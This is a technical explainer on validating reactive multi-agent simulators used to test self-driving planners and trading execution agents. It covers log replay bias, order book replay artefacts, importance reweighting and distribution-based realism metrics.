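# Validating reactive multi-agent simulators used to test self-driving and trading agents

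## Simulators whose other agents react, and what it means to validate one

A reactive multi-agent simulator is a computer model of a shared environment, such as a road or a stock exchange, in which simulated participants choose each action based on what has happened so far. Developers of self-driving cars and automated trading systems use these simulators to evaluate new software before using it around real people or with real money. Validating a simulator means finding out whether it is good enough for that purpose.

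Suppose a company rewrites its planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. The old planner waited for long gaps before merging onto a motorway, and the new one takes shorter gaps. Whether the change is safe depends largely on how the driver behind reacts when a car merges close ahead. The company may have thousands of hours of recorded driving, but in those recordings its car waited for long gaps, so the driver behind had nothing to react to.

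Testing a trading agent raises the same problem. Suppose a fund wants to buy 200,000 shares in a day, a purchase traders call a metaorder. It has a new execution strategy, a program that splits the metaorder into small orders and decides when to send each one. Buying on this scale tends to push the price up. This effect is called market impact, and its size depends on how other traders react. The exchange's records of past days don't include these orders, so they don't show how other traders would react to them.

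In both fields, the software being tested is called the agent under test, and the other drivers, pedestrians or traders are called background agents. A log is a recording of real interaction, such as vehicle tracks or order messages. The simplest way to turn a log into a test is log replay, in which the background agents repeat their recorded actions whatever the agent under test does. In finance this is the ordinary backtest, and *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) compares it with interactive simulation, using the same historical data and trading agents for both. Replay results become biased once the agent under test departs from the record, which is why people build more complicated simulators.

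An open-loop test presents recorded situations one after another and scores the agent's output on each, but the output does not affect the next situation. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change the situations it meets next. Log replay falls between the two, because the tested agent's actions affect its own later situations but not what the other agents do. A rollout is one simulated continuation from a given starting situation. Because background agents often act partly at random, the same start can lead to many different rollouts.

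### One model for the agent under test, another for everyone else

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition in traffic simulation that the self-driving company Waymo launched in 2023, contains a compact statement of what a simulator needs for this purpose. Entrants receive about one second of recorded motion and a map, and must produce 32 rollouts of the next eight seconds. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, accept only models that divide each time step in two. In slightly simplified notation, let $x_t$ be the state of the vehicle under test at step $t$, let $y_t$ be the states of all the background agents, and let $h_t$ be everything up to the step before: past positions, the map and the traffic signals. The probability of a rollout of $T$ steps is then

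$$p(x_{1:T},\, y_{1:T} \mid h_1) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(x_t \mid h_t)\; q(y_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $\pi$ moves the vehicle under test and $q$ moves everyone else. At each step, both models use the same history to choose the next movements, without access to each other's current choice. The simulator then adds the results to the history for the next step. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the full eight seconds take eighty steps.

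The product form lets developers use one simulator to test many releases. Because $\pi$ is a separate factor, a developer can replace the old planner with the new one and leave $q$ unchanged. This doesn't work with a model that samples the paths of all the vehicles jointly, including the vehicle under test, because the other vehicles' paths already depend on the path the model sampled for the vehicle under test.

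Montali and colleagues also exclude simulators in which each road user has its own model, but every model generates all eighty steps from the opening scene alone. The result factorises properly and may look like ordinary traffic. However, the background cars' paths are fixed before the new planner makes its first move, so in testing they behave much like a replay.

The equation does not guarantee that $q$ gives sensible output after a swap. A learned $q$ comes from histories in which an earlier vehicle drove, and a new planner will eventually produce histories unlike any of them. Waymo's page for the competition, *Sim Agents*, claims only that the traffic model could "in principle" work with new releases. The competition does not test the swap either. Entrants upload finished trajectories, including those of the vehicle under test, and Waymo scores that vehicle, like all the others, on how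 closely it resembles the log.

The same division appears outside this competition. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) updates the planner's vehicle and the surrounding traffic with separate models ten times a second. In a market simulator, $\pi$ is the execution strategy and $q$ is the other traders. Unlike vehicles, traders interact through an exchange, which has exact rules.

### What an exchange does with an order

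*Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders.

| Side | Price | Shares | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.03 | 300 | 09:31:07 |
| Sell | 10.02 | 200 | 09:31:05 |
| Sell | 10.02 | 100 | 09:31:02 |
| Buy | 10.00 | 400 | 09:31:04 |

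The ask is the lowest price anyone offers to sell at, here 10.02. The bid is the highest price anyone offers to buy at, here 10.00. The mid price is halfway between them, at 10.01.

The agent under test sends an order to buy 400 shares at up to 10.03. The exchange matches it with the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first, a rule known as price-time priority. The agent gets 100 shares from the order of 09:31:02, then 200 from the order of 09:31:05, and the last 100 at 10.03. It pays 10.0225 a share on average, the ask rises to 10.03, and the mid price rises by half a cent. With a limit of 10.02 instead, the agent would have bought 300 shares, and the unfilled 100 would have stayed in the book as the new bid at 10.02.

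Gould and colleagues call an order that trades on arrival a market order and one that waits in the order book a limit order. A trader can cancel a waiting order. A market log is a sequence of short messages. In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026), each message has a type, a price, a size and the time since the previous message.

All of this is bookkeeping that a simulator can copy faithfully, because the half-cent rise follows from the rules alone. What happens in the next second depends on how other sellers react. They may refill the level at 10.02, or they may notice a determined buyer and raise their offers to 10.05. A simulator with a flawless matching engine will still get this part of market impact wrong if its background traders behave unrealistically.

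### How background agents choose their actions

The simplest background agent follows a fixed rule. For cars this is usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

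$$\text{acceleration} \;=\; a \;-\; a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} \;-\; a\,(s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad \text{where}\quad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The constants describe the driver: desired speed $v_0$, maximum acceleration $a$, comfortable braking $b$, the time gap $T$ kept to the car ahead (here $T$ is not the number of steps in a rollout), the distance $s_0$ kept when stopped, and an exponent $\delta$, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4. The first subtracted term reduces the acceleration as the car nears its desired speed. The second makes the car brake when the actual gap is small compared with the desired gap $s^*$.

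An IDM car doesn't react to a vehicle cutting in until the simulator counts that vehicle as the car ahead. Treiber and colleagues set $v_0$ at 120 km/h, $a$ at 0.73 m/s², $b$ at 1.67 m/s² and $T$ at 1.6 seconds; this example assumes 2 metres for $s_0$. A car doing 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind another at the same speed, accelerates gently at 0.55 m/s². If the vehicle under test drifts over from the next lane, also at 20 metres per second, into a position 17 metres ahead, the IDM car keeps accelerating during the drift. Once the simulator counts the newcomer as the car ahead, the desired gap of 34 metres is twice the actual one, and the acceleration drops in a single step to −2.3 m/s². A person who had watched the drift might have eased off a second earlier, or closed up to keep the other car out, but the equation can't represent either response.

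The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) has no term for a car alongside, behind or on a crossing road, and it doesn't steer. It didn't need these features for its original purpose, modelling single-lane freeway traffic with lane changes deliberately left out. A city simulator has to get the steering from somewhere else. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that IDM cars follow the lane centre in nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, and the paths of recorded human drivers in the simulator Waymax. Their own planner had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. They attributed 55.6% of these collisions to unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving straight into the vehicle under test.

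Under the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car gives way to whatever is ahead in its lane and ignores everything else. Montali and colleagues call IDM traffic overly accommodating, while Peng and colleagues find it uncooperative at junctions. Both descriptions fit the model's equation, though they seem to conflict.

Models that learn from logs predict each road user's movement instead of computing it from a rule. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cuts recorded tracks into half-second pieces and groups them into a vocabulary of standard movements. It trains a neural network to predict each road user's next movement from its own past, its neighbours within 50 metres and the nearby road, much as a language model predicts the next word. In simulation, the network selects a movement for every road user, the simulator carries out the movements, and the process repeats from the new scene.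 The researchers perturb the movements during training so that the network also learns from positions slightly off the recorded track. Without this, small errors build up over a simulation run until cars collide or leave the road.

A model of this kind can respond to a car drifting in from the side, because that car is among its inputs. But it may not respond as a person would, because its training objective rewards matching the recorded next movement, and the recorded driver was reacting to what the recorded vehicle did. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) judge that most models learned from logs either ignore the vehicle under test or react to it only to a limited degree, and that they react less as a rollout gets longer. They were presenting a rival method, which is a reason to discount their assessment somewhat.

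Designers also decide how often a learned agent observes its surroundings and replans. *BehaviorGPT* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) predicts motion in patches of several time steps, and whoever runs the simulator can adjust how much of a patch the agents carry out before they plan again. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that commits to half a second of motion covers 10 metres without reacting to anything.

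In market simulation, the model predicts the next order message. In *TradeFM* (2026), the model predicts a trade, a matching engine executes it, and the updated market state goes back into the model. Market logs pose a difficulty that traffic logs do not because, as *ABIDES* (2019) points out, the stream of real orders does not show who sent each one. *Towards Realistic Market Simulations* (2021) avoids this problem by using a single "world" agent to represent the whole market, then adds a separate trader to test whether the world agent responds. *Prospects of Imitating Trading Agents in the Stock Market* (2025) instead predicts only the messages of one chosen trader, which requires data that identify that trader.

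Self-play needs no recorded behaviour. Copies of one learning program control all the cars, and each improves by trial and error against the others. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving program this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. They rewarded it for reaching a goal and penalised it for faults such as collisions and running red lights. They weighted these rewards and penalties differently from car to car, which produced cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few willing to drive against the traffic. The cars could not observe one another's weights or goals, so they had to cope with all these kinds of driver.

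Agents trained by self-play do react to unfamiliar behaviour, because they have practised against all the disturbances that other learners create, but they may not react as humans would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, observe that self-play can produce conventions that work among the learners but are alien to people. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. When the researchers placed a plain self-play driver among replayed human traffic, it caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Loosely tying the training to thirty minutes of recorded human driving reduced this to 0.7%. That is a sizeable improvement, but replayed drivers cannot react, so the test does not show how real drivers would have responded.

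Market researchers more often build a population of traders by hand. ABIDES, an open-source simulator introduced in 2019, is a common platform for this. Its traders and exchange communicate only through messages, as *ABIDES-Gym* (2021) describes, and a new trading agent can join by communicating in the same way. *Equitable Marketplace Mechanism Design* (2022) describes some of the standard types of trader. Market makers continuously quote prices for both buying and selling and earn the difference. Fundamental investors arrive at random times, each with a noisy estimate of the share's true value, and buy if the market price is below that estimate or sell if it is above. Momentum investors are also available. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) adds "zero intelligence" traders, which follow a simple randomised strategy, and belief-learning traders, which use recent orders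 to estimate how likely a new order is to succeed.

Every reaction in a population like this follows a rule that somebody wrote, so the reactions are easy to inspect, but the rules also partly determine the test's result. The fundamental investors estimate a "true" value that comes from outside the simulation, either from a random process or from historical prices. If the agent under test buys heavily and drives the price above that value, the fundamental investors sell, which pushes the price back down. Real traders might instead suspect that the buyer knows something and raise their own estimates, which these simulated investors cannot do, however carefully they are tuned.

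Simulators often mix the types. In nuPlan-R, only the vehicles that interact most strongly with the planner's vehicle are reactive, and the rest follow the log. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) offers rule-based, learned and self-play cars as traffic, but the pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded tracks. Calling a simulator "reactive" therefore does not specify which agents react, what they react to, or how soon they do so.

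### Calibration, validation and three different claims

Calibration sets a simulator's parameters so that its output fits data. Validation uses evidence left out of calibration to test whether the simulator is good enough for a stated use. The two are easy to confuse, particularly for trader populations, where researchers tune many parameters until the simulated market looks right.

The original IDM work shows the difference fairly well. Treiber and colleagues chose most of the constants once, based on typical traffic flows and plausible driver behaviour. They then simulated freeway sections up to 13 km long, using only the flows and speeds measured at the two ends and withholding the readings from up to eight detectors in between. The simulation reproduced the observed patterns of congestion, at least qualitatively. The separation between fitting and testing was not perfect, because they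 varied the time gap $T$ to represent the bottleneck on each road. Even so, the result supports using the model to reproduce how jams form and spread on a freeway. It is hardly any evidence about how one driver reacts when a self-driving car cuts in, which planner tests now use the same equation to simulate.

A stated use implies a claim, and people who validate reactive simulators make claims of three kinds.

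The most modest claim is resemblance, meaning that simulated behaviour has the same statistics as recorded behaviour. Developers test this by comparing rollouts with logs they kept out of training. Waymo's challenge does this with a realism score, which measures how probable the recorded future is under the simulated ones. Such evidence is plentiful because any new log can be used.

A stronger claim is that when the agent under test does something that isn't in the log, the background agents react as real people would. Resemblance to the log can't establish this, because replayed traffic matches the log exactly and doesn't react at all. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) lists validity under intervention as a separate requirement, which earlier surveys of the field had not properly addressed. Testing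 it requires making the agent under test depart from the log, then comparing the background agents' reactions with evidence of how people react to that kind of departure. A log records only one continuation of each situation, so this evidence has to come from experiments with human drivers, comparable events elsewhere in the data, or the price paths that followed real metaorders. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures market impact itself in learned order book models.

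A release decision relies on the claim that the simulator passes agents that would do well in reality and fails those that would not. Whether that claim holds depends on the agent as much as on the simulator. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, a rule-based planner outscored a self-play planner 63.9 to 58.1 in traffic made up of IDM cars, but lost 55.4 to 58.0 in traffic made up of aggressive self-play cars. At most one of these rankings can be right for a given real road, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

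Even if a simulator's agents react realistically overall, its verdict on a planner can be wrong, because the planner may fail only in rare situations that the simulator handles badly. Some verdicts don't require realistic reactions everywhere. For example, a simulator that overstates every collision rate by half can still rank two planners correctly, though it would be useless for checking either of them against a fixed safety limit. Direct evidence for a verdict comes from agents that have already run both in the simulator and in the real world, with their collisions or trading costs known in each. A new release of an agent has no real-world results yet, so the developer has to argue from earlier releases and explain why the new one is similar enough for the comparison to hold.

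## Why replayed data gives wrong answers

A log shows what other people did while the recorded car or trader behaved in one particular way. A test of new software needs to know what those people would have done if it had behaved differently. To put this exactly, let $x_{1:t-1}$ be the moves the agent under test has made before step $t$, and let $y_t(x_{1:t-1})$ be what everyone else would do at step $t$ after those moves. The log supplies $y_t(x^{\text{log}}_{1:t-1})$, but the test needs $y_t(x^{\text{new}}_{1:t-1})$. Log replay simply assumes that the two are equal:

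$$y_t(x^{\text{new}}_{1:t-1}) \;=\; y_t(x^{\text{log}}_{1:t-1}) \quad \text{for every } t$$

The assumption holds only if nobody would have reacted to the difference between the two sets of moves.

A recorded car either braked at a given moment or didn't, so nobody can directly check what would have happened otherwise. Only a model can supply that missing history. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, by Balch and colleagues, makes the same point about markets: once a trader has placed an order, nobody can find out how prices would have moved without it. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) starts from a queue of orders observed while a trader was executing a metaorder, and simulates the paths the queue might have taken without the metaorder. These paths depend on an assumed model of how orders arrive and how the metaorder affects them.

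### Why more logs of the same kind don't help

Suppose the old planner never merged into a gap shorter than three seconds. Another thousand hours of its driving would give a more precise estimate of how people behave when a car merges well ahead of them, but the test doesn't need that estimate. The extra data would still contain no case of the planner merging into a 1.5-second gap, so the test would be just as biased.

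*Autonomy 2.0* (2021) is more optimistic, arguing that a simulation's fidelity scales with the data behind it. But its argument concerns learned reactive simulators, which can draw on how other drivers in the log interacted, and some of those drivers will have merged into short gaps.

*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of more data by training a traffic model on 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of driving. When the self-driving car was held to its recorded path, the simulated cars were an average of 4.28 metres from their recorded positions after five seconds with 10 hours of data, and 2.99 metres with 1,000 hours. The researchers also placed a stationary car in front of a moving one. With 10 hours of data, 95% of these scenes ended without a collision, and with either 100 or 1,000 hours, 97% did, so this easy test left little room for improvement. Log replay had no position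 error but collided in every stationary-car scene.

### A car that brakes

In a recorded log, a car travels at a steady 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the simulation, the new planner controls the front car and brakes at 3 m/s², perhaps because it leaves more room for a pedestrian near the kerb. The replayed follower continues at 15 metres per second, as it did in the log. After $t$ seconds the gap has shrunk by $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 3 \cdot t^2$ metres, which reaches 20 when $t = \sqrt{40/3}$, or about 3.65 seconds. The follower then hits the front car at a relative speed of about 11 metres per second.

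A real driver would slow down. The last column of the table is for a driver who takes one second to react and then also brakes at 3 m/s².

| Seconds since braking began | Tested car's distance behind its logged position | Gap to replayed follower | Gap to follower who reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 18.5 m | 18.5 m |
| 2 | 6.0 m | 14.0 m | 15.5 m |
| 3 | 13.5 m | 6.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 3.65 | 20.0 m | 0 m (collision) | 10.5 m |

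Both cars eventually stop, five metres apart.

The second column causes the problem. Bergamini and colleagues use the term simulation drift for what happens as the tested car's actions depart from the log. Montali and colleagues also call it pose divergence, and include differences in heading, speed and acceleration as well as position. While the car brakes steadily, its distance from the logged position grows with the square of time, so even gentle braking can cause a false crash. In this example, any steady braking harder than about 0.63 m/s² causes a collision within an eight-second rollout. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in replay tests of four planners. 98% of the collisions that were not the planner's fault were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s².

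Discarding every rear-end collision as an artefact would also discard real faults. Bergamini and colleagues examined the rear-end collisions in their own replay tests and found that some happened because the planner was driving slightly slower than the recorded car, but others happened because it had failed to set off at a green light.

Replay can also hide a fault. The same planner had learned not to start at a junction while the cars around it stood still. Under replay, those cars moved off when they had in the log, and the planner followed. In the reactive simulator, they never moved off, so the planner stayed where it was. However, the simulated traffic had also learned by imitation and had the same flaw, so the simulator may have caused some of the standstill.

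### An order book that refills

A market replay can offer the agent under test shares it has already bought. Suppose the best bid is 10.00 and sellers offer 300 shares at each of 10.02, 10.03 and 10.04, so the mid price is 10.01. In the log, nobody buys from the seller at 10.02 all morning, but every minute this seller cancels the order and immediately places another of the same size at the same price.

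The agent under test now buys 300 shares at the start of each minute for three minutes. Its first purchase empties the level at 10.02. When the logged cancellation arrives, there is nothing left to cancel, so the simulator skips it. The simulator still adds the logged replacement order to the book, and the agent buys another 300 shares at 10.02. The same thing happens a minute later, so the agent has bought 900 shares at 10.02 from someone who never offered more than 300 at once.

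A real seller who had just sold 300 shares might have no more to sell, or might ask for a higher price. If the seller doesn't return, the second purchase costs 10.03 a share and the third costs 10.04. The agent then pays $18 more for its 900 shares than they would cost at the starting mid price, compared with $9 more in replay.

Replay through a matching engine includes what Nigmatulin and colleagues call mechanical impact, the price change that comes from removing orders from the book. But *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) notes that the rest of the order flow does not react to the agent's trades.

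Replay can also overstate the price the agent would pay. If the agent makes all three purchases within one second, before any new sell orders appear in the log, it pays 10.02, 10.03 and 10.04 in replay. Real market makers might have offered new shares at 10.02 between purchases.

### Large orders in replay and in interactive markets

Balch and colleagues compared price movements after a large order in both kinds of simulation. The replay used an hour of real order messages, with 86,615 events. A test trader sent a single order to buy twice the number of shares on offer at the best price. They repeated this at 100 different moments, did the same for sell orders, and compared each run with a replay in which the trader did nothing. The mid price jumped and then moved back towards its historical path. It returned and stayed there after sell orders, but came back more slowly after buy orders and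 did not fully settle. Larger orders, up to ten times the size of the best quote, produced bigger jumps and slower recoveries.

The interactive market contained 100 "zero intelligence" traders, who set their prices using a noisy estimate of the share's value. The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, so any difference between the runs came from the order. A real market can't provide this comparison because it produces only one history. Across 100 such pairs, the price settled at a new level and did not return to the old one.

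Balch and colleagues suggest several reasons. The order leaves fewer orders in the book, but this effect can't last long, because each background trader cancels its old orders whenever it comes back to the market. A longer-lasting cause is that the background traders now hold different numbers of shares than they would have without the order, and the value they place on one more share depends on how many they already have. Some of them also accept the current market price when it is good enough, so a changed price alters what they do next.

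Only the shapes of the two price moves can be compared, not their sizes, because the two tests used different data and orders. The replay used real data and orders sized by the best quote, while the interactive market was artificial and its test trader bought or sold everything available within 1% of the best price. Balch and colleagues point out that a lasting effect agrees better with existing models of market impact, but their background traders were very simple. The researchers conclude that neither method is clearly better.

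*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) tested the same trading agent under replay and in a reactive model, a neural network that generates the next order from the recent state of the book and recent trades. The agent split a large purchase into equal parts over five minutes, and on average it accounted for 70% of the volume traded in that time. Under replay, while the agent was buying, the price rose further than in the reactive model, but it dropped back to its historical level soon after the buying stopped. In the reactive model, about two thirds of the peak rise remained, close to what one empirical study of real metaorders (large orders executed in smaller parts) had found.

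The price rises more under replay because an agent responsible for 70% of trading buys faster than the logged sellers refill the book, as in the order book example but over one second. Replay made the purchase look too expensive while it was going on, then showed no lasting effect on the price. A fund planning to continue buying the next day would therefore assume a starting price that was too low.

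Coletta and colleagues also had an agent keep a large buy order waiting at the best bid for five minutes. The replayed price barely moved, because a waiting order removes nothing from the sell side and the logged traders don't react to it. In the reactive model the price rose, the same direction as in the empirical work they cite. The size of the rise is doubtful, since their model reacted more strongly to waiting orders than to immediate purchases. They had not expected this, and attributed it partly to the model relying too much on the balance between buy and sell orders at the best prices.

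### Which way the error runs, and what agents learn from it

Replayed drivers usually look too aggressive because they never give way. Montali and colleagues say these drivers "heavily overestimate the aggressiveness of real actors". Replayed markets usually make trading look too cheap because prices don't move away from a persistent buyer. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) warns that a simulator overstates profits and understates risk if it ignores how its user's trades affect the market. The planner that waited for its neighbours and the agent that made up 70% of trading are exceptions, so a developer can't correct replay results by always adjusting them in the same direction.

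Replay can favour the worse of two driving planners, so the false collisions it produces are not a safety margin. When a planner brakes for a pedestrian, the replayed car behind does not react and can hit it, while a planner that keeps to the logged speed avoids the collision. In trading, the usual error is overstated profit, which may be harder to catch. Engineers will suspect the simulator when they see one car drive straight into the back of another, but they have little reason to question a profitable backtest.

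Agents trained on replayed data adapt to the errors it causes. A driving agent trained against replayed traffic has good reason to keep to the recorded speed and stay out of other vehicles' way, because none of them will brake for it. A trading agent trained in a replayed market can learn to buy exactly as fast as the log refills the order book, and to ignore any lasting effect of its trades on the price. Nigmatulin and colleagues say that a trading agent trained on the wrong response to its orders will learn mispriced policies.

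Replayed cars can still be better than reactive ones for training a driving program. *Waymax* (2023) reports an experiment in which a program learned by trial and error, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The version trained among reactive cars, which followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), collided in 6.5% of scenarios when tested among IDM cars and 25.2% when tested among replayed ones. The version trained among replayed cars collided in 4.9% and 8.7%, respectively. The researchers think the first version had learned to exploit cars that always stop for it.

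Training with better reactive traffic seems to work better than training with replay, though not by much. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), training with learned reactive traffic generally led to fewer collisions than training with replay. The advantage shrank when the agent replanned every half second, and an even mix of reactive and replayed cars worked best overall. In *SimScale* (2025), two versions of a driving model scored 44.4 and 46.7 when trained on reactive simulated data, against 43.7 and 45.6 when trained on non-reactive simulated data, even though the reactive data contained fewer examples.

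Replay is still not a good test. An agent can learn something useful from training in unrealistically demanding traffic, but a test has to estimate how the agent will do among real people.

### Why reweighting the log needs overlapping actions

There is a way to evaluate a new agent from old logs without simulating anyone's reactions. It gives more weight to recorded episodes in which the old agent happened to act as the new one would. Under the product formula given earlier for a rollout, the probability of an episode is the agent's part, $\pi$, multiplied at each step by everyone else's part, $q$. Dividing the episode's probability under the new agent by its probability under the old one cancels every $q$, because the other people are the same in both cases. Each episode then gets the weight

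$$w \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(x_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t \mid h_t)}$$

The method fails if the old agent never did what the new one would do, because the denominator is then zero and there is no episode to reweight. It is almost as bad if the old agent did so only rarely. If the old planner accepted short gaps in 1% of its opportunities and the new one accepts them in 80%, each recorded short merge multiplies the journey's weight by 80. A journey with five of them gets a weight of about 3.3 billion, but the old planner would have produced such a journey only once in ten billion. The estimate would depend on a handful of episodes, and there might be none.

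The old agent's reasons for acting may also have affected the outcome directly. Suppose a recorded car braked because a child ran towards the road, and the driver behind slowed down after seeing the same child. If the log doesn't include the child, the following driver will seem to have reacted to the braking. Similarly, a fund may have bought heavily on days when good news was already pushing prices up. Randomising the action removes this problem. A developer could have a planner pick its following distance at random within a safe range, or have an execution strategy randomly vary the timing of its orders, and record the probability of each choice.

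However, nobody should randomise dangerous merges on a public road, so the method is most useful for modest changes. Ordinary market history doesn't help much either. Coletta and colleagues observe that studying the lasting effects of a market feature requires periods in which that feature stayed fixed, and that the history contains too few of them.

### When replay is good enough

Replay is the most accurate simulation available if the tested car repeats the log exactly, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *ReactSim-Bench*. Jerome, Palmer and Savani (2022) make the same point in *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* about a trading agent that places no orders. Replay is also the right choice for open-loop tests.

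In other cases, replay's accuracy depends on how far the agent departs from the record. Jerome and colleagues consider replay reasonable for small orders, provided the agent doesn't make up too large a share of the order flow. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the agent's price impact is negligible.

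Whether an order counts as small depends on the market. An order that has no noticeable effect on the price of a heavily traded futures contract could move the price of a share that few people trade.

In driving, the time since a car departed from its log matters as much as the size of the departure. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² is half a metre behind its logged position after one second, two metres behind after two seconds and 32 metres behind after eight. Replay may therefore be acceptable for the first second or two of a rollout and useless by the eighth. Two metres makes no difference on an empty road but can change who goes first at a junction. In markets, replay stays acceptable for much less time, because automated traders can react to an order within a fraction of a second.

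Some developers deliberately keep departures from the log small. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a planner against replayed traffic and uses the car's distance from its recorded path in the reward. The method avoids reactive traffic because the recorded path is a sensible reference only while everyone else behaves as recorded. Staying near the path also keeps the planner where replay is most accurate. This approach would be of little use for testing the planner that takes shorter gaps, because merging into a shorter gap is itself the departure from the log.

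## Scoring simulated traffic against recorded traffic

Replacing replayed traffic with reactive traffic only helps if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Comparing their rollouts with held-out logs is hard because drivers in the same situation act differently, and a good simulator should reproduce that variety.

### Why collision counts and average distance mislead

A low collision rate is not enough to show that simulated traffic is realistic. Real drivers rarely crash, but a simulator can also avoid every collision by keeping all vehicles parked, as Montali and colleagues point out. Zero is also the wrong target, because recorded traffic contains apparent collisions. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, ran their collision check on recorded traffic and found a collision in 5.2% of scenes, even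 though they had left out stationary vehicles. Most of these were presumably small errors in the recorded positions, since real crashes are much rarer. They also found a vehicle crossing the edge of the road in 14.4% of recorded scenes.

Another common measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between each simulated road user and its recorded position at the same moment. It penalises reasonable behaviour that differs from the recording. Suppose a road forks, half of all drivers go each way, and the recorded car went left. A few seconds later, the two branches are 40 metres apart. A simulator that correctly sends the car left in half of its rollouts and right in the other half has errors of 0 and 40 metres, or 20 on average. A simulator that always sends the car straight into the barrier between the branches also has an error of 20 metres.

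*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) notes that once a simulated car has left its recorded path and got into a dangerous situation, abruptly returning to that path may not be the most realistic next move, even though it would reduce the error.

Some developers therefore score only the rollout closest to the log. The TrafficSim paper, which describes an early learned simulator, used the closest of 15. This solves the fork problem because some rollouts will go left, but the others can contain anything, including crashes, without affecting the score.

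### Distances between distributions

A fairer test compares the whole range of simulated behaviour with that of recorded behaviour. For one quantity, such as speed, it sorts the recorded and simulated values into the same bins. The share of recorded values in bin $k$ is $p_k$, and the share of simulated values is $q_k$.

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each histogram with the average of the two, $m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2$:

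$$\text{JSD}(p,q) \;=\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}}$$

It is 0 when the histograms are identical and about 0.83 when they have no occupied bin in common.

The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift the simulated values to turn them into the recorded ones. For a single quantity it equals the area between two curves, $F_p(v)$ and $F_q(v)$, which give the shares of recorded and simulated values at or below $v$:

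$$W(p,q) \;=\; \int \left| F_p(v) - F_q(v) \right| dv$$

Suppose every recorded car drives at 10 metres per second, while every car drives at 12 in one simulator and at 20 in another. With bins one metre per second wide, neither simulator's speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded speeds, so the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.83 for both. The Wasserstein distance is 2 metres per second for the first and 10 for the second, so it shows that the first is closer to the recorded traffic. But it can hide rare errors. If one simulated car in a thousand drives 10 metres per second too fast and the rest are correct, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 metres per second.

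Montali and colleagues list earlier projects that used these measures. Symphony applied the Jensen-Shannon distance to the curvature of vehicles' paths, and BITS applied the Wasserstein distance to speed and to jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

Both distances can miss errors if developers pool values from the whole dataset. If there were equally many motorway and city cars, a simulator could swap the two groups' speeds and still match the pooled speed histogram. Montali and colleagues found that such a pooled comparison had limited sensitivity in their experiments. Comparing scene by scene would expose the swap, but a log contains only one continuation of each scene, which is too little to show the range of possible outcomes.

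Likelihood scoring avoids this problem. The evaluator uses the rollouts to estimate how probable each outcome was, then looks up the probability of the one that occurred. A simulator scores badly if none of its rollouts resembles the recorded behaviour, but it loses much less for a few implausible rollouts. If a car crashes in 3 of 32 rollouts but didn't crash in the log, the recorded outcome still has an estimated probability of 29/32, or about 0.91.

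The choice of metric can determine which of two simulators looks better. Wang and colleagues added a filter to a learned simulator to steer cars away from collisions, red-light violations and other abnormal behaviour. The pooled Jensen-Shannon distance improved from 0.0102 to 0.0092 for speed and from 0.0296 to 0.0220 for turning speed, though it got slightly worse for the spacing between neighbours. But Waymo's likelihood-based realism score fell from 0.7647 to 0.7189, with the biggest drop in the motion features.

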